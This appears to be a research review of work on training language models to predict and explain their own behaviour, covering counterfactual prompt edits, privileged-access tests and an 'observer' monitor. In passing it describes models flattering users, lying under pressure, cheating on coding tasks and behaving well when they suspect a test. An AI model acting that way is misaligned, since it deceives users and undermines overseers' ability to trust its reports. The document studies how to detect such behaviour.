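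The best evidence that the head loss can affect what a model writes comes from an artificial task with a two-layer network. Ananthula and Kumarappan used activation patching to replace the hidden states over one rationale with those from another. Patching after the first layer changed the claim in 73% to 89% of cases in models trained with the head loss, and in 31% of cases in the model trained without it. That model still made correct claims, so it must mostly have worked them out from the problem and ignored the rationale. Patching after the second layer had no effect in any model, because no later layer remained to carry the change to the claim.

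In the Lean experiment, patching strongly shifted the head's prediction but had a noisier effect on the words the model was likely to write. So the head loss can make a claim depend on a rationale, but so far this has been shown clearly only on a toy problem.

Ananthula and Kumarappan also describe a stricter design in which the claim can draw only on the explanation, not directly on the problem. SELOR similarly predicts only through a rule, but its prediction depends on the rule itself. In the stricter design, the claim depends on hidden states over the explanation, and the code experiment shows that such states can carry correct information while the words are false. A claim could therefore be right for reasons that the explanation doesn't contain. Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest using RL to reward what the model writes when a program can verify it.

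### Finding causes by editing prompts

No program can check why a chatbot chose one television show over another. Karvonen and colleagues instead rerun the model on edited prompts, using a pipeline called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

1. The model under study responds to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
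2. A second model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags surprising behaviour.
3. An agent, here a model that can run its own experiments, guesses at causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, measuring how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge model checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Qwen3 8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model chose it 30 times out of 30, and in its reasoning it credited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end, the model chose it 4 times out of 30, so the show's position mattered far more than the model's reasoning suggested.

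Each experiment becomes a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. Karvonen and colleagues label the claim true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by no more than 15, and they leave out the cases in between. The false claims are fairly hard to spot because the agent considered those edits promising enough to test. The label comes from rerunning the model, so the agent's bad guesses are still useful.

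Karvonen and colleagues also used these claims to test whether a model's activations reveal causes. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge claims about Gemma 3 27B from the transcript alone, then gave it one of three tools that describe activations in words. They measured AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random true claim above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Claude's AUROC was 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The researchers examined one tool's descriptions in detail and found that these usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. As in the code experiment, a concept can be readable in the activations even when its effect is not.

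### Predicting an edit or explaining the behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues used the investigations to train models in two ways. In the first, the model sees its own response and a claim about an edit, and answers "Yes" or "No". In the second, it explains the behaviour in a report that lists the causes, the experiments that support them and the guesses that failed.

Opus investigated Qwen3 8B, so Qwen3 8B could have improved by imitating a stronger model. In another experiment, the much larger Qwen3.5 397B investigated itself, which avoided this problem.

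They then tested both models on hints, which neither kind of training had targeted. Some hints were a user's opinions about a Reddit post, and others were cues in exam questions, such as a professor's view. The hint had changed the answer in half of the cases, so guessing whether it had would give 50% accuracy. The accuracies below are calculated from the error rates that Karvonen and colleagues report.

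| Model and training | Opinions on Reddit posts: before → after | Cues in exam questions: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, predicting edits | 50% → 86.5% | 50% → 65% |
| 397B, predicting edits | 50% → 55.5% | 59% → 72% |
| 8B, explaining | 50% → 51% | 54% → 50.5% |
| 397B, explaining | 50% → 65% | 67.5% → 70.5% |

Training on predictions helped in all four tests. Training on explanations helped only the larger model, whose average accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68, and most of that gain came from the Reddit posts. The smaller model's explanations almost never cited the user's opinion as an influence before this training, but did so more than 80% of the time afterward, whether or not the opinion had affected the answer.

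For the larger model, though, both kinds of training raised average accuracy by roughly nine points. After prediction training, the model still rarely answered "Yes", even when the hint had changed its answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that its probabilities separated these cases from the others better than its answers did, so a lower threshold for "Yes" would raise its accuracy.

The exam questions are also an imperfect test of self-knowledge, because someone who knows the subject can guess fairly well whether the cue mattered without knowing much about the model. When the cue points to the correct option, a model that chooses that option would often have chosen it anyway. Karvonen and colleagues think this helped Opus 4.8, which they used as an outside comparison.

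On new investigations, both prediction-trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts. The explanations did worse and helped only weak simulators. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference to any simulator.

Part of the reason is probably that a prediction question names a possible cause, whereas a model asked for an explanation has to find one in a long prompt. The reports used for training may have made this worse. The report on the random-number function, for example, includes the agent's measurement that the error still occurred about 57% of the time when the inputs were renamed "upper" and "lower". A model explaining a new behaviour has run no experiments, so training it to imitate such reports teaches it to make up results. Believing these results can reduce a strong simulator's accuracy more than a weak one's, because a strong simulator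 can already predict well from the transcript.

Explanation training consistently helped on the simpler measure of whether the explanation mentioned the trigger when there was a single clear one. But the same pipeline produced both the training reports and the reference answers, and Karvonen and colleagues treat this result as preliminary.

### The privileged-access test

A model might predict its own behaviour well because it can use its internal states, or because its training examples taught it how this particular model tends to behave. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, reserve the word "introspection" for knowledge that originates in internal states and is not contained in or derived from training data. Their test compares two models, A and B. Both train on the same examples of A's behaviour, then predict what A will do on new prompts:

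self-advantage = accuracy of A's predictions about A − accuracy of B's predictions about A.

If A does better, the examples alone can't explain the difference, because B had them too. Binder and colleagues found a self-advantage when models predicted simple properties of their responses to hypothetical prompts, but had no success with more complex tasks or ones that required generalising far beyond the training data. Karvonen and colleagues report that they also found no advantage when the question was whether a hint had influenced an answer.

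Karvonen and colleagues ran the same test with CHIVE claims. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated this with claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. All four trained models matched or came close to Opus 4.8, which had no such training.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports the opposite result for hints. The researchers trained both models to explain how hints affected Qwen's answers, a task much like Guo and colleagues' Hint-MMLU.

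| Model explaining Qwen3 8B | Whether the answer changes (F1) | What the answer would be | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 87.0 | 90.6% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 70.5 | 71.6% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 44.4 | 35.3% | 8.9% |

A gap of 25 points on the strictest measure is too large to be noise.

### What could explain the conflict

The likeliest explanation, I would say on the evidence so far, lies in the tasks.

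A model can test whether "Hint: A" affected its answer by answering the question again while ignoring the hint, as Guo and colleagues' models may have done. The new answer is a single letter, which a network can compute without writing anything. Llama can't do this for Qwen, because it would get Llama's answer instead of Qwen's. A CHIVE claim is about how often something happens in long responses, and the model has to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately, so it can't write those responses first.

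In the comments on the forum post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a *Looking Inward* researcher mentions "self-simulation" of this kind as a possible mechanism. Self-simulation would fit the paper's success on simple tasks and failure on complex ones. It doesn't explain why *Looking Inward* found no advantage for hints, though the paper used a different pair of models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Researchers could test the idea on CHIVE claims about behaviour that shows in the first word of a response. If self-simulation is the mechanism, Qwen should beat Llama on those claims.

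Karvonen and colleagues offer two other possibilities. The effect may be fragile, and the researcher in the forum discussion agrees that experiments with no self-advantage are easy to find. Or a model may have to learn the general pattern of its behaviour before it can benefit from privileged access, and may need more data to do so when the behaviours are as varied as CHIVE's.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports a separate experiment that counts somewhat against the second possibility. In it, models were trained to describe what activates particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama had reached 71% of its final score on one measure, while Qwen had reached 35% of its own, lower final score. Llama therefore had an advantage from early on. But describing features is a very different task, and the result may not carry over to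 conversations.

The two studies may also have used different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Karvonen and colleagues say that both used the instruction-tuned version. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* names the model without "Instruct" in the hint experiment, although it distinguishes the two versions elsewhere. If that experiment used the version without instruction tuning, the task may have been harder for Llama for reasons unrelated to access to Qwen.

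*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes this objection more generally. It argues that a model may predict itself better than another model does because the two differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. Karvonen and colleagues ran the test in both directions, which rules out one model just being better at predicting everything, but these differences could still explain why a model predicts itself well.

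In the feature experiment, Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative of Llama 3.1 8B, described the newer model's features as well as that model did itself (77.0 versus 76.2). Qwen scored 70.3. If a relative can do equally well, the access isn't private to the model, and similar activations may be enough. A stricter test for hints would use a close relative as model B.

### A larger gap with a weak comparison

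*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports an even larger self-advantage. The researchers gave Qwen3.6 27B an additional role, the "observer", which uses the same parameters as the assistant but answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. They trained the observer on questions whose answers they could check against the assistant's responses, then tested whether it could detect flattery, lies told under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and similar behaviour.

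The observer's average AUROC was 0.907. Two larger outside models trained on the same data, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, scored 0.684 and 0.647. Another outside model, which read the transcripts without this training, scored 0.828, about 0.08 below the observer. The two trained models' scores therefore underestimate how well an outside model can do, perhaps because the training suited them badly.

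That lead almost disappeared when the models reasoned first and then stated a probability. The observer scored 0.823 and an outside model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.822. The researchers suspect that stating a single number loses information contained in the model's token probabilities. They leave open whether the observer introspects or has only learned a good model of the assistant, because all of its training answers came from visible behaviour.

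### Accurate rules without privileged access

A rule can be accurate no matter which model states it. "This model misstates the range when a function's inputs are called max and min" is correct if renaming the inputs removes the error. The prediction-trained Qwen models were often right about the effects of such edits, but showed no sign of privileged access. On the full set of claims, including those that Karvonen and colleagues had filtered out as too vague or confounded, the Qwen models did slightly better than Opus 4.8.

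Without privileged access, however, there is less reason to ask the model itself. A developer could ask a stronger model, or one with no motive to hide anything. Self-reports would still be convenient because they don't require a second model. Using a drift penalty like Guo and colleagues', Karvonen and colleagues trained a model to give self-reports with almost no change to its ordinary behaviour. The penalty did not improve the predictions, which is what one would expect if the model was relying on general patterns it had learned about itself.

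Privileged access wouldn't necessarily produce a rule either. A model can detect that a hint changed its answer to a question by answering it with and without the hint. It could do this for every question and still be unable to state which kinds of hint it tends to follow.

The difference matters most when nobody can rerun the experiment. For example, developers would like to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. No simple edit to the prompt removes that suspicion while leaving the rest of the prompt alone, and all of CHIVE's training examples come from behaviour that simple edits can change. A model that has learned only the patterns in those examples may not report anything useful about its suspicions.

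Learned patterns can also become outdated. Further training of the kind Guo and colleagues used would show whether CHIVE's patterns had. Researchers could train the 8B model to choose shows regardless of their position in a list, then check whether it still predicted that moving *Phineas and Ferb* would make a large difference.
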